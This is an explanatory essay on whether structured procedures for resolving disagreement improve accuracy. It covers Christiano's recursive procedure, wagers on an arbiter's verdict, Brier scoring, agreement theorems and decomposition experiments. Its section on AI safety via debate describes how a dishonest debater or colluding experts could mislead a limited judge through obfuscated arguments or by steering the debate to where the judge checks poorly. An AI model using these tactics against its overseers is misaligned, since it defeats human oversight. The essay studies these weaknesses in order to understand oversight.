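# Do structured procedures for resolving disagreements improve accuracy? The evidence, and why it is hard to produce

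## The procedure, and what it means for it to work

A structured procedure for resolving disagreement is a set of rules for people who disagree about a question and want to get closer to the answer. The rules can determine which smaller question to take up next, when to stop arguing, and who decides if neither side gives way. They matter most when neither a proof nor an experiment will settle the question in time, as with the effects of a new policy or the state of a technology in twenty years.

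Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described one such procedure in the 2018 essay *Argument, intuition, and recursion*. Two disputants, Alice and Bob, disagree about a complicated question, and an arbiter, Judy, wants to know the truth and makes the final decision. Judy can also be one of the disputants, and the steps stay the same. Christiano did not claim to have answered the empirical question of whether people who follow the procedure end up with more accurate beliefs.

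### The steps

1. Alice explains her view of the main question as a set of answers to simpler subquestions.
2. Bob points out which of those answers he rejects. On each one the two talk until they "agree to disagree": they check that they mean the same thing by the subquestion, and each takes account of the other's belief and of whatever quick arguments the other cares to make.
3. They pick the most significant disagreement left and treat it as they treated the main question, with subquestions of its own.
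4. They keep going down until they have no significant disagreement about subclaims, perhaps because the claim has become so simple that Judy feels able to judge it directly.
5. If they still differ at that point, Judy decides.
6. Alice and Bob both revise their intuitions in the light of the result, including their sense of how far to respect each other's opinion on questions of that sort. Then they start again from the top.

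Christiano's thinking about "takeoff speeds" (how abruptly AI would advance around human-level ability) illustrates the levels. One subquestion is how much to infer from the difference between chimps and humans. That depends in turn on how far evolution was optimizing for the traits that changed so sharply between the two. Alice and Bob could disagree at either level, or at many others.

Christiano treats any disagreement between Alice and Bob as rival predictions about what Judy will ultimately believe. Judy can therefore settle any of these disputes, because her verdict shows that at least one prediction was wrong. This doesn't require assuming that Alice and Bob are rational.

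He expects repeated passes to end in one of two ways. Alice and Bob may absorb each other's intuitions until they roughly agree, which might take as long as it took them to develop those intuitions. If they keep disagreeing instead, the simple average of their views will do better than at least one of them, and often better than both, so a sensible disputant should start to defer. If neither does, Judy can decide how much weight to give each opinion.

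### Why they start again

A commenter on *Argument, intuition, and recursion* asked how this differs from the usual practice of working through a tree of arguments and counterarguments. Christiano replied that people usually hope to resolve each low-level disagreement and use the results to answer the main question, but a complicated argument can have far too many disputed subquestions for that to work. He wants Alice and Bob to treat each resolved disagreement as an observation about their intuitions, which can change their answers to many subquestions they never reach.

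His example is an economist who wants to know how a steel tariff affects employment. She starts by calculating the answer with a textbook model. After working through enough such models, she can guess the result without calculating, and she can use these quick guesses to see which complications, such as frictions in the labor market, would change the conclusion. That teaches her which assumptions matter, and she builds better models. Christiano describes his own reasoning about the future in the same way. After examining a question, he changes both his belief about it and the intuition that gave him the wrong first answer. He thinks changing the intuition is where "99% of the important stuff happens", because the same intuition generates answers to many other questions.

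If he is right, an experiment that only records whether one dispute ended in a better answer will miss most of the benefit he hopes for. The experimenter would also have to check whether Alice and Bob do better on questions they never discussed.

People who train their intuitions on arguments may get better at predicting further arguments without getting better at predicting the world. Another commenter raised this worry with an example from economics. A professional policy analyst had followed the research on minimum wages for almost twenty years and had strong intuitions about it, yet he could not say in advance which part of the labor market would adjust when the minimum wage went up. Far more direct evidence exists on minimum wages than on takeoff speeds. One man's account of himself doesn't prove much, but the weakness it points to is real. Christiano accepts part of this. He agrees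 that the economist in his example would do better to train on real outcomes wherever she has enough of them. He argues for training on arguments because in many domains she doesn't, since policy experiments are expensive and predictions about the future can take years to check.

He wrote that he could offer little evidence that the approach works, because even if the method were excellent, demonstrating the benefit "would still be a massive scientific project". He did not say what the project would involve.

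### Bets on Judy's verdict

Christiano had worked out a related scheme four years earlier. In *Of arguments and wagers*, which he wrote in 2014 and reposted in 2020, Alice and Bob both care about Judy's opinion, but Judy has much less time than they do and may not understand the key considerations. So she has them bet on what she will believe once she has heard the arguments, rather than on the facts themselves.

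Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-in-three chance of convincing Judy. Each should then be willing to risk $200 to win $100. Judy can take both bets. She collects $200 from the loser, pays the winner $100, and keeps $100 whichever way she decides. She raises the stakes until either the odds Alice and Bob will accept converge or her guaranteed profit is large enough to pay for her time. If the odds converge, she adopts them as her probability without hearing the argument. Otherwise, she listens to it.

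Betting on parts of the argument saves more of Judy's time. If Alice offers a summary of some study, Bob can offer a rival summary, and the two can bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. They can bet money or, as Christiano suggests, "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time, with a starting allotment equal to the total time she is willing to spend. With *N* comparable claims, the stake on any one should stay below about 1/√*N* of the pool (a tenth for a hundred claims), or the outcome will depend too much on luck.

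His example is a dispute about how many trees there are in North America, in which Alice and Bob are experts and Judy knows nothing. In the easy case, both experts know the facts and one wants to mislead her. They break the total into Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Bob lies about the United States, Alice bets against him, and they split that figure into trees east and west of the Mississippi. They keep splitting until they disagree about the trees on a particular hill, which is easy to check. Bob can foresee this, so he should be unwilling to bet much on the lie. When the experts have different information and neither is lying, they agree where they can and bet on probabilities elsewhere.

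The procedure suits a dispute about the number of trees unusually well, because someone can settle the last subquestion by counting the trees on a hill. A dispute about takeoff speeds ends instead with a claim that Judy finds simple enough to judge, and she may judge it wrongly.

A commenter on the 2020 post objected that the final odds would depend on which disputant was richer and so more tolerant of risk. He added that the two experts could cooperate to mislead Judy on anything more complicated than a yes/no question. Christiano thought a large enough budget of minutes would deal with the difference in wealth. He conceded more on collusion, saying that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that Judy has to rely on there being enough experts who want to. He thought the proposal was simple enough to try for real, and hoped people would eventually see "how it works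 and why it fails".

### Decomposition, arbiter, repetition

Double crux is a conversation technique that CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, teaches at its workshops. Two people who disagree about a statement A work without a judge to find a second statement B that they also disagree about. Either of them must be willing to change their mind about A if they turn out to be wrong about B. If A is "middle school students should wear uniforms", B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The two can then look for evidence on B, or for a further statement that their disagreement about B depends on. CFAR counts finding B as a victory, since both now accept that A depends on B. *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien's handbook version, likewise sets the goal as agreeing on a shared causal model rather than settling the question. It also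 notes that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

Comparing double crux with Christiano's procedure shows which parts an experimenter could add or take away. Both use decomposition, the breaking of a question into subquestions whose answers together bear on it. Only Christiano's has an arbiter who rules when the disputants get stuck. His also has repetition in a particular sense, the return to the main question with altered intuitions, and by his own account most of the value lies there. (Sabien's last step is "Repeat!", but what the partners repeat is the search for a deeper crux.)

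To find out what each part contributes, the experimenter would give similar disputants the same questions under different rules. In the first group, Alice and Bob argue about the main question as a whole and Judy rules on it. In the second, they break the question down but have nobody to appeal to. The third group goes through the full procedure once, and the fourth does so many times. Good results under one set of rules don't necessarily carry over to the others. For example, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate, in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human then judges which gave the most true, useful information. If people judged such debates well in an experiment, that would support the use of an arbiter, but it would be weak evidence, if any, that Alice and Bob come away with better intuitions.

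### Scoring accuracy

Accuracy is how close a stated belief is to the truth. Measuring it requires ground truth, an independently known answer to score the belief against. One commenter on the 2018 essay proposed testing two rival approaches by defining them precisely, having a third party who knows neither approach choose cases with known outcomes, and seeing which approach predicts more outcomes correctly.

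For beliefs that people state as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for the U.S. Weather Bureau, because forecasters had learned to play the existing scoring systems by forecasting something other than what they expected. For a yes/no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error on "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and come out twice as large.)

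The score rewards honesty. If Alice believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, she should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. She gains nothing by exaggerating, or by hedging.

Accuracy can fall while other things that people take as signs of a successful conversation improve. Say Alice gives an event a 90% chance, Bob gives it 30%, and it happens. Alice scores 0.01 and Bob 0.49, for a mean of 0.25. If Bob had talked Alice down to 30% beforehand, they would have agreed completely, Bob would have been very persuasive, and both might have rated the conversation highly. But their mean score would have been 0.49, nearly twice as bad.

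Compromise does not prove that a procedure worked either. If Alice and Bob had simply averaged their answers to 60%, the result would have scored 0.16, better than their mean score of 0.25. The squared error of the average equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the answers (here 0.25 − 0.36/4). Averaging requires no discussion, so a procedure that only brings the disputants to the midpoint adds nothing, even though their mean score improves. A fair test therefore has to compare the procedure with averaging.

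### What Judy would believe and what is true

If the procedure works as Christiano intends, Alice and Bob learn to predict perfectly what Judy would believe after examining the arguments. Her beliefs may still be false. At best, Christiano writes, the procedure will "extract the logical consequences of Judy's beliefs and standards of evidence", much as his economist can discover only what her textbook assumptions already imply. It also doesn't help when Alice suspects Bob of reporting his evidence selectively, because Judy still has to decide whom to believe.

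The size of the gap depends on how often Judy is right. If her considered verdicts on yes/no questions match the truth 70% of the time, disputants who predict her perfectly and state her verdict with certainty will have a mean Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% to every question. If they know her record and state her verdict at 70% confidence, they score 0.21. So it matters that somebody has checked the arbiter's verdicts against known answers, which disputants cannot do if they only ever learn the verdicts.

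The same difficulty affects bets that people settle by asking experts. In the online discussion *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields*, one participant remarks that everything depends on how well the bettors think the expert community tracks the truth. Replacing Judy with somebody else may also change the verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay about learning human values by asking people questions, warns that people's biases interact with how they are asked, that some people answer much better than others, and that people will still disagree even apart from that. Scoring Alice and Bob against Judy's final opinion therefore measures how well they understand Judy. To find out whether their beliefs became more accurate, a researcher needs an answer that does not come from her.

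## What theory predicts

Before anyone runs an experiment, we can use algebra to work out how well Alice and Bob could do by averaging their answers, and when breaking a question down should make those answers better or worse. Theorems also cover when honest people must agree, and what a limited judge can learn from two opponents. These theorems rest on assumptions that real disputants and judges satisfy only in part.

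### Splitting the difference

Let *t* be the truth. Alice's estimate *a* misses it by *x* = *a* − *t*, and Bob's estimate *b* misses it by *y* = *b* − *t*. The midpoint of the two estimates misses by (*x* + *y*)/2, and multiplying out both sides confirms that

((*x* + *y*)/2)² = (*x*² + *y*²)/2 − (*x* − *y*)²/4.

Since *t* cancels in *x* − *y*, the last term is (*a* − *b*)²/4, so the midpoint reduces squared error by the same amount whatever the true value is.

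Averaging the earlier forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 lowers the score by 0.6²/4 = 0.09, whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the forecasts' mean score is 0.25 and the midpoint scores 0.16. If it doesn't, the forecasts score 0.81 and 0.09, a mean of 0.45, and the midpoint scores 0.36. Any procedure has to beat the midpoint's score. If a long conversation lowered the disputants' mean score from 0.25 to 0.20, both might feel that it had worked, but averaging their original forecasts would have lowered it to 0.16.

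When the event happens, Alice scores 0.01 and beats the midpoint. The midpoint can beat both disputants on a single question only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, if a hill has 300 trees and Alice says 260 while Bob says 380, the midpoint is off by only 20. Probabilities for a yes/no event can't fall on opposite sides of the truth, because the outcome is 0 or 1. But Alice may be closer on one question and Bob on the next, so the midpoint can still beat both over many questions. Christiano's case for deferring relies on gains adding up in this way. After twenty disagreements as wide as 0.9 against 0.3, the midpoint's total score is 1.8 lower than the average of the two disputants' totals, so at least one of them does worse than the midpoint by 1.8 or more.

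*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses the term "bracketing" for estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. In its experiments, people commonly expected the average of two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge. If Judy shares that belief, she may choose one estimate when averaging the two would be more accurate.

The size of the gain depends on how different the disputants' errors are. Yaniv et al. (2012) treat an estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random error, but if Alice and Bob are both biased upward, their average will be too. The random error also shrinks less when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. If their random errors have equal variance and a correlation of *ρ*, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + *ρ*)/2. This halves the variance when the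 errors are independent, reduces it by a quarter when the correlation is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged when the correlation is 1.

### When breaking a question down helps

Suppose Judy wants to know how many trees a country has. She could guess the number directly, or she could multiply the country's area by the share covered by forest and by the number of trees per square kilometre of forest. The errors are easiest to follow in logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

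Suppose the log error of her direct guess has a standard deviation of 1.0, so she is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. The three parts are easier to estimate, and each has a log error with a standard deviation of 0.4 (a factor of about 1.5). If the three errors are independent, their variances add, and the product has an error of √(3 × 0.4²) = 0.69, or a factor of 2. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles and the error is √0.96 = 0.98, hardly better than her direct guess. Above a correlation of about 0.54, the direct guess is more accurate.

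The parts also have to be much easier to estimate than the whole. Three parts with errors of 0.6 each give a combined error of 1.04, even if the errors are independent. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a similar expression for probabilities, relating the random error of a decomposed estimate to the characteristics of its components. Constant bias, however, compounds. If Judy estimates all three parts 20% too high, her product is 73% too high.

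Errors in Christiano's procedure are likely to be correlated because Alice answers all of her own subquestions. Christiano cares about intuitions because a single one generates answers to many questions. If an intuition misleads Alice on one subquestion, it will probably mislead her on others. Judy could ask a different person about each part, but that may not make the errors independent. The philosopher Christian List and the economist Franz Dietrich warn that people often rely on similar information and influence one another, according to *How groups make good decisions* (2026), LMU Munich's account of their study.

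They also describe a problem for panels. A majority can accept A, accept that B follows from A, and still reject B. Take three arbiters:

| | Is A true? | Does B follow from A? | Is B true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Arbiter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Arbiter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each arbiter is consistent, yet the panel accepts B if it votes on the subquestions and rejects B if it votes on the main question. Decomposing the question therefore changes the verdict even though no arbiter's views have changed. List and Dietrich discuss one way to avoid the contradiction, which is to settle the key questions first and infer the rest. This makes the panel consistent but doesn't guarantee that the inferred answer is true.

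### How the choice of steps can mislead

Suppose Alice gives a claim a 90% chance of being true. Bob splits it into eleven smaller claims that must all be true, and asks her how likely each is if the ones before it hold. If she answers 99% every time, her answers imply a probability of 0.99¹¹, or 89.5%, for the original claim. To keep her 90%, she has to go above 99% on at least one step. Bob can then object that nobody knows enough about such a complicated matter to be that sure of any step. If she lowers every answer to 95%, the implied probability falls to 57%.

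Bob could do this to almost any view, including the opposite one, without knowing anything about the subject. Decomposition is a good move only if both disputants think it divides the question sensibly, and when the question is complicated, much of their disagreement may be about how to divide it. Christiano's procedure offers some protection because Alice explains her view through subquestions she chose herself, though she may choose ones that favour her.

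Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find such probabilities hard to supply. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of his passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by what he believed in 2015, when he should have imagined how he would see Trump after four surprising successes. He adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. He also says that people often overlook other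 routes to the same outcome.

Correlation between the stages matters here, as it does between Judy's errors. If a candidate has a 50% chance of passing each of the six stages, they pass all six 1.6% of the time when the stages are independent, and 50% of the time when anyone who passes one is certain to pass the rest.

One failed forecast, chosen after it had started to fail, is weak evidence against the method in general. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the tournament's top forecasters used stages all the time. Measuring how much this helped them would take experiments.

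Splitting a claim into alternatives, rather than steps, tends to raise people's estimates of its probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the specific ways it could happen, and less probable when the description lists specific alternatives to it. The paper calls this kind of listing "unpacking".

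Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when some of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 physicians at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50% on average. The others were given three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Their estimates for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

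In another experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each judged one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students judged either survival or death in hospital for the same patient, the two averages came to 99%, so people weren't simply inflating whatever they were asked about. (Even that is not universal. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found pairs of complementary judgments that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less.)

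The abdominal pain case shows that the two groups were inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth. The heart attack case is more informative about accuracy, because every group's estimates were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that unpacking the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence. So Bob might help Alice by listing the ways she could be wrong, or he might talk her out of a correct view with a long enough list, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell which he has done.

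### Agreement between perfect reasoners

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people, say Alice and Bob, cannot agree to disagree under certain conditions, which *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states exactly. Both are Bayesians, who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. They start from the same correct prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence). They also have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, meaning that Alice knows Bob's estimate, Bob knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Under these conditions their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

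Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* examines how long two honest, rational people would have to talk to reach agreement. Suppose they take turns announcing their estimates, each revising in response to the other. To come within *ε* of each other with probability 1 − *δ*, they need on the order of 1/(*δε*²) messages, however much each of them knows. Coming within 0.1 in nine cases out of ten takes something like a thousand messages, and each message can be as short as two bits. Aaronson had expected to find that such people could disagree because the conversation would take too long, but he found that this is not the main obstacle.

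The computation needed to behave like a perfect Bayesian is more of a problem. In Aaronson's method, computation time grows exponentially in 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶), an expression that equals a billion for the same targets. Aaronson says this is not practical.

In one of Christiano's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but few people expect that much deference in a real conversation. Alice and Bob also have very different intuitions on a range of questions, which is hard to reconcile with a shared prior. Aaronson replies to such cases by asking what made the priors differ, and why anyone should favour their own prior once they know.

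Even perfect reasoners can agree on a poor estimate. Aaronson sets accuracy aside, and points out that two people who ignored all their evidence and both said 50% would agree without talking. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) accordingly treats when an agreed estimate is roughly correct as a separate question.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example in which nobody ignores any information. Alice and Bob both see the result of a coin flip, and each also sees a private digit, 0 or 1. The chance that their digits differ is 10% if the coin lands heads and 90% if it lands tails. When asked how likely the digits are to differ, both give the same estimate, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates. If they showed each other their digits, they would know the answer for certain. A procedure that looks for disagreements would not help them, because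 they already agree.

Agreement brings accuracy when two people's information is substitutable in a strong enough sense, roughly that each person's information adds less the more is already known of the other's. The risk of agreeing on a wrong answer is greatest when each person holds information that is useless without the other's. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds something similar for decisions: when two parties exchange views on the best action until they agree, the value of the result decays exponentially in the problem's communication complexity, the amount of information they would have to exchange to solve it.

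### A limited judge and two perfect debaters

Christiano's procedure has an arbiter, and the best-known theoretical result about arbiters concerns debate. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one adviser gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

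PSPACE is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A theorem shows that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who can get the right answer from a debate between two opposed advisers with a polynomial number of statements, provided both advisers play optimally.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. The judge can't check roughly 10³⁰ numbers one by one, so Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half. They then divide it the same way. After about a hundred rounds, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice can't win with a false total if Bob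 always picks a half with a false count, so her best strategy is to tell the truth. Christiano's bets about the trees of North America follow the same pattern.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and say that it is an empirical question whether people are good enough judges. Their doubts, set beside the prime example, show where people are likely to fall short:

- Bob always finds the false half. Human disputants miss flaws, and an obfuscated argument, whose faulty step neither side can locate, defeats them both. Optimal play is out of reach for any practical system, so what matters is how debaters behave when they only come close to it.
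- The judge gets the last step right. People are prone to belief bias, which means that they judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The last step may also involve concepts they have never met.
- The pieces add up. Counts of primes can be summed, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether zooming in on one consideration gives the right result when a judge has to weigh many kinds of evidence against one another.
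- Nothing is random. If each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose a series of events that are plausible one at a time and wildly improbable together. Scenarios about the next twenty years invite the same trick.

The debaters also have to be better than the judge at something relevant to the question. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving says the meaning of "better" will vary with the task, since knowing more facts differs from reasoning better.

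A liar can also influence where the debate ends. If Judy is good at checking most numbers but bad at a few, Alice can put the false count among those few. Judy's average accuracy on subquestions would then overstate her accuracy on the ones a dishonest debater steers her towards.

Researchers have since looked for protocols that require less of the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only based on checks that each have a bounded chance of passing a false claim. Experiments with AI debaters have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify.

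### Correlated errors and fallible arbiters

An arbiter who picks the better of two forecasts more often than chance can still do worse than averaging them. Suppose Alice argues for 0.9 and Bob for 0.3, and Judy adopts the forecast she thinks is closer. If the event happens, her squared error is 0.01 when she picks correctly and 0.49 when she doesn't, so she has to pick correctly about 69% of the time to beat the midpoint's 0.16 on average. If the event doesn't happen, she has to pick correctly more than 62.5% of the time, so being right 60% of the time isn't enough in either case.

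We can't derive from theory how often real arbiters pick correctly, or how strongly people's errors on related subquestions are correlated. An experimenter can estimate how often arbiters are right by using disputes with known answers, provided these resemble the disputes in which people would use the procedure. Estimating the correlation requires known answers to the subquestions as well as the main question. Judy's errors may also be correlated with Alice's and Bob's. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook, Judy will confirm the mistake that Alice and Bob took from it.

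## Experiments on breaking questions into parts

Psychologists have tested decomposition since the 1970s, mostly by asking people for numbers they are unlikely to know, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States grew in 1969, and checking their answers against an almanac. In most of these experiments each person works alone, so they test only whether people answer a question more accurately after answering smaller questions about it, which is one part of Christiano's procedure. More recent experiments put people in groups and let them break the question down together.

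### One person, one number

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions of this kind. About half answered directly. The others answered only smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, this second group estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those that had a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and how much of the film was colour. The people who wrote the smaller questions didn't know the true answers either.

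Armstrong and colleagues scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. If the truth is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both get an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess gets 1.

Decomposition had a lower median error than direct estimation in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one, and did very slightly worse in the other. Nine of the differences were statistically significant. Decomposition was particularly good at preventing huge errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. Cash prizes for the best answers made no clear difference.

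The less the students knew, the more decomposition helped. It hardly mattered when they estimated the number of American families, because the typical direct answer was already within about 40% of the truth. The hardest question concerned a contest in which Philadelphia high schools competed to send in the most handwritten postcards advertising a chewing gum. In one set of classes, the median direct guess was wrong by a factor of 831, and the median decomposed guess by a factor of 148. That is a large improvement, but nobody could use the answer. (The true total was 66.5 million. The published article misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it.)

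MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, varied how much help people got. They asked 16 questions, such as how many people work in American hospitals, under five conditions:

- The most-aided group received a complete recipe, estimated every part, and combined the parts as instructed.
- A second group estimated the same parts, but had no instructions for combining them.
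- A third group listed whatever factors they thought relevant, estimated each one, and then answered the main question.
- A fourth group made a list without estimating anything on it.
- The last group got no help.

In general, the more structure people were given, the more accurate their answers were and the closer they were to one another. But the experimenters had already worked out how to break each question into parts, which a person with a real question has to do themselves.

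### When it makes things worse

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalyzed the data from these studies and found that decomposition helped mostly with one kind of question, though the studies had made it look almost free of risk. In the 1988 experiment, six questions had very large answers on which people disagreed widely, such as the number of cigarettes Americans consume. On these, the combined estimate of people who answered directly was typically wrong by a factor of 99, compared with 3 for people who used the full recipe. Five other questions had smaller answers on which people roughly agreed, such as the number of physicians. On these, decomposition was less accurate, with answers wrong by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for direct answers.

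They then ran a new experiment with 280 people recruited through advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon, randomly assigning them to answer directly or in parts. The last two columns below give the average error ratios (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few wild guesses).

| Question (United States unless stated) | True answer | Answered directly | Answered in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
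| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
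| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. Only five of the ten differences are statistically clear: the improvements on the coin, area, accidents and wheat questions, and the decline on the immigrants question.

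MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for large numbers as roughly a 20-fold improvement. To get this figure, they subtracted one error ratio from the other on each question and took the median difference. Dividing the ratios is a more natural way to measure improvement, and it gives a median gain of only three- or fourfold. The gains also varied widely between questions, from a 50-fold reduction in error on car accidents to a reduction of about a fifth on athletic shoes.

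The accident question shows that decomposition can fix severe underestimates. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, far below the true 24 million. People seem to have settled too soon on a number that felt large. The middle half of the decomposed answers ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a range that includes the true figure.

By contrast, breaking up the question about Argentine immigrants made the answers worse. Most people's direct guesses were reasonable, with the middle half between about 2,000 and 20,000. The decomposed version began with the population of the United States, which MacGregor and Armstrong had expected their subjects to know, but the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of almost two. Each of the parts was also as uncertain as the immigration figure, and multiplying them increased the error, so the middle half of the decomposed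 answers ran from about 4,000 to 550,000.

Even when decomposition helped, it mainly prevented very bad answers. Across the ten questions, 10.9% of the direct answers came within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of the decomposed ones. People who answered in parts were somewhat less confident, expecting 32.6% of their answers to be that close, compared with 38.9% for people who answered directly. So breaking a question down may well help Alice if she wants to know whether the answer is nearer a million or a hundred million. But if she and Bob already agree to within 20%, these results give them little reason to expect it to help.

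Based on their findings, MacGregor and Armstrong recommended first checking that people are unsure of the answer, then asking about 20 people for an estimate. If the higher guesses have seven or more digits, they suggested considering decomposition. Finally, they advised comparing the spread of the direct and decomposed answers, and using the direct answers if they are closer together.

The last step would have failed badly on the question about car accidents. Most people guessing directly had made the same mistake, so their guesses were closer together than the decomposed ones. Anyone following the advice would have chosen answers that were wrong by a factor of 93 over answers that were wrong by a factor of less than 2.

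There are also reasons to doubt the seven-digit threshold. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined large numbers as those with more than seven digits, and changed the definition after analysing the earlier studies. The original definition would have excluded the area of the United States, which has exactly seven digits and was one of their best results. They also point out that the number of digits depends on the unit, since a distance has many more digits in inches than in miles. The more basic condition, that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole, agrees with theory and doesn't depend on units. But it isn't sufficient either, at least in this small set of questions, because people found the parts of the presidents question easier than the whole and still did slightly worse with them.

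Alice and Bob will often disagree about a probability rather than a quantity. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. The students judged some probabilities directly, and the researchers calculated others from conditional probabilities the students supplied. The calculated probabilities were more accurate on a quadratic score, a type that includes the Brier score, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers' explanation is that combining several judgments cancels some of the random error and makes extreme probabilities less extreme. Averaging repeated answers to the original question could do much the same. To show that answering the parts brought out extra knowledge, an experimenter would have to compare the calculated probabilities with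 such an average.

### Who chooses the parts

Finding the subquestions is the hardest part of the job, and in nearly all of the experiments so far, someone else had done it for the participants. In Christiano's procedure, Alice has to find them herself, with Bob objecting to them.

Armstrong and colleagues asked 11 people to break down two questions for themselves and gave 11 others a version already broken down. Those who made their own breakdown did worse on both questions, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The 1988 results point the same way, since accuracy generally rose with structure and people who listed their own factors had less of it.

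People may be able to improve with training. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to construct their own calculations to evaluate an answer they had been given. Bob is in a similar position when Alice gives him a number and he wants to know whether to believe it. After training, people could construct complete and useful calculations, but wrong facts could still seriously bias the results.

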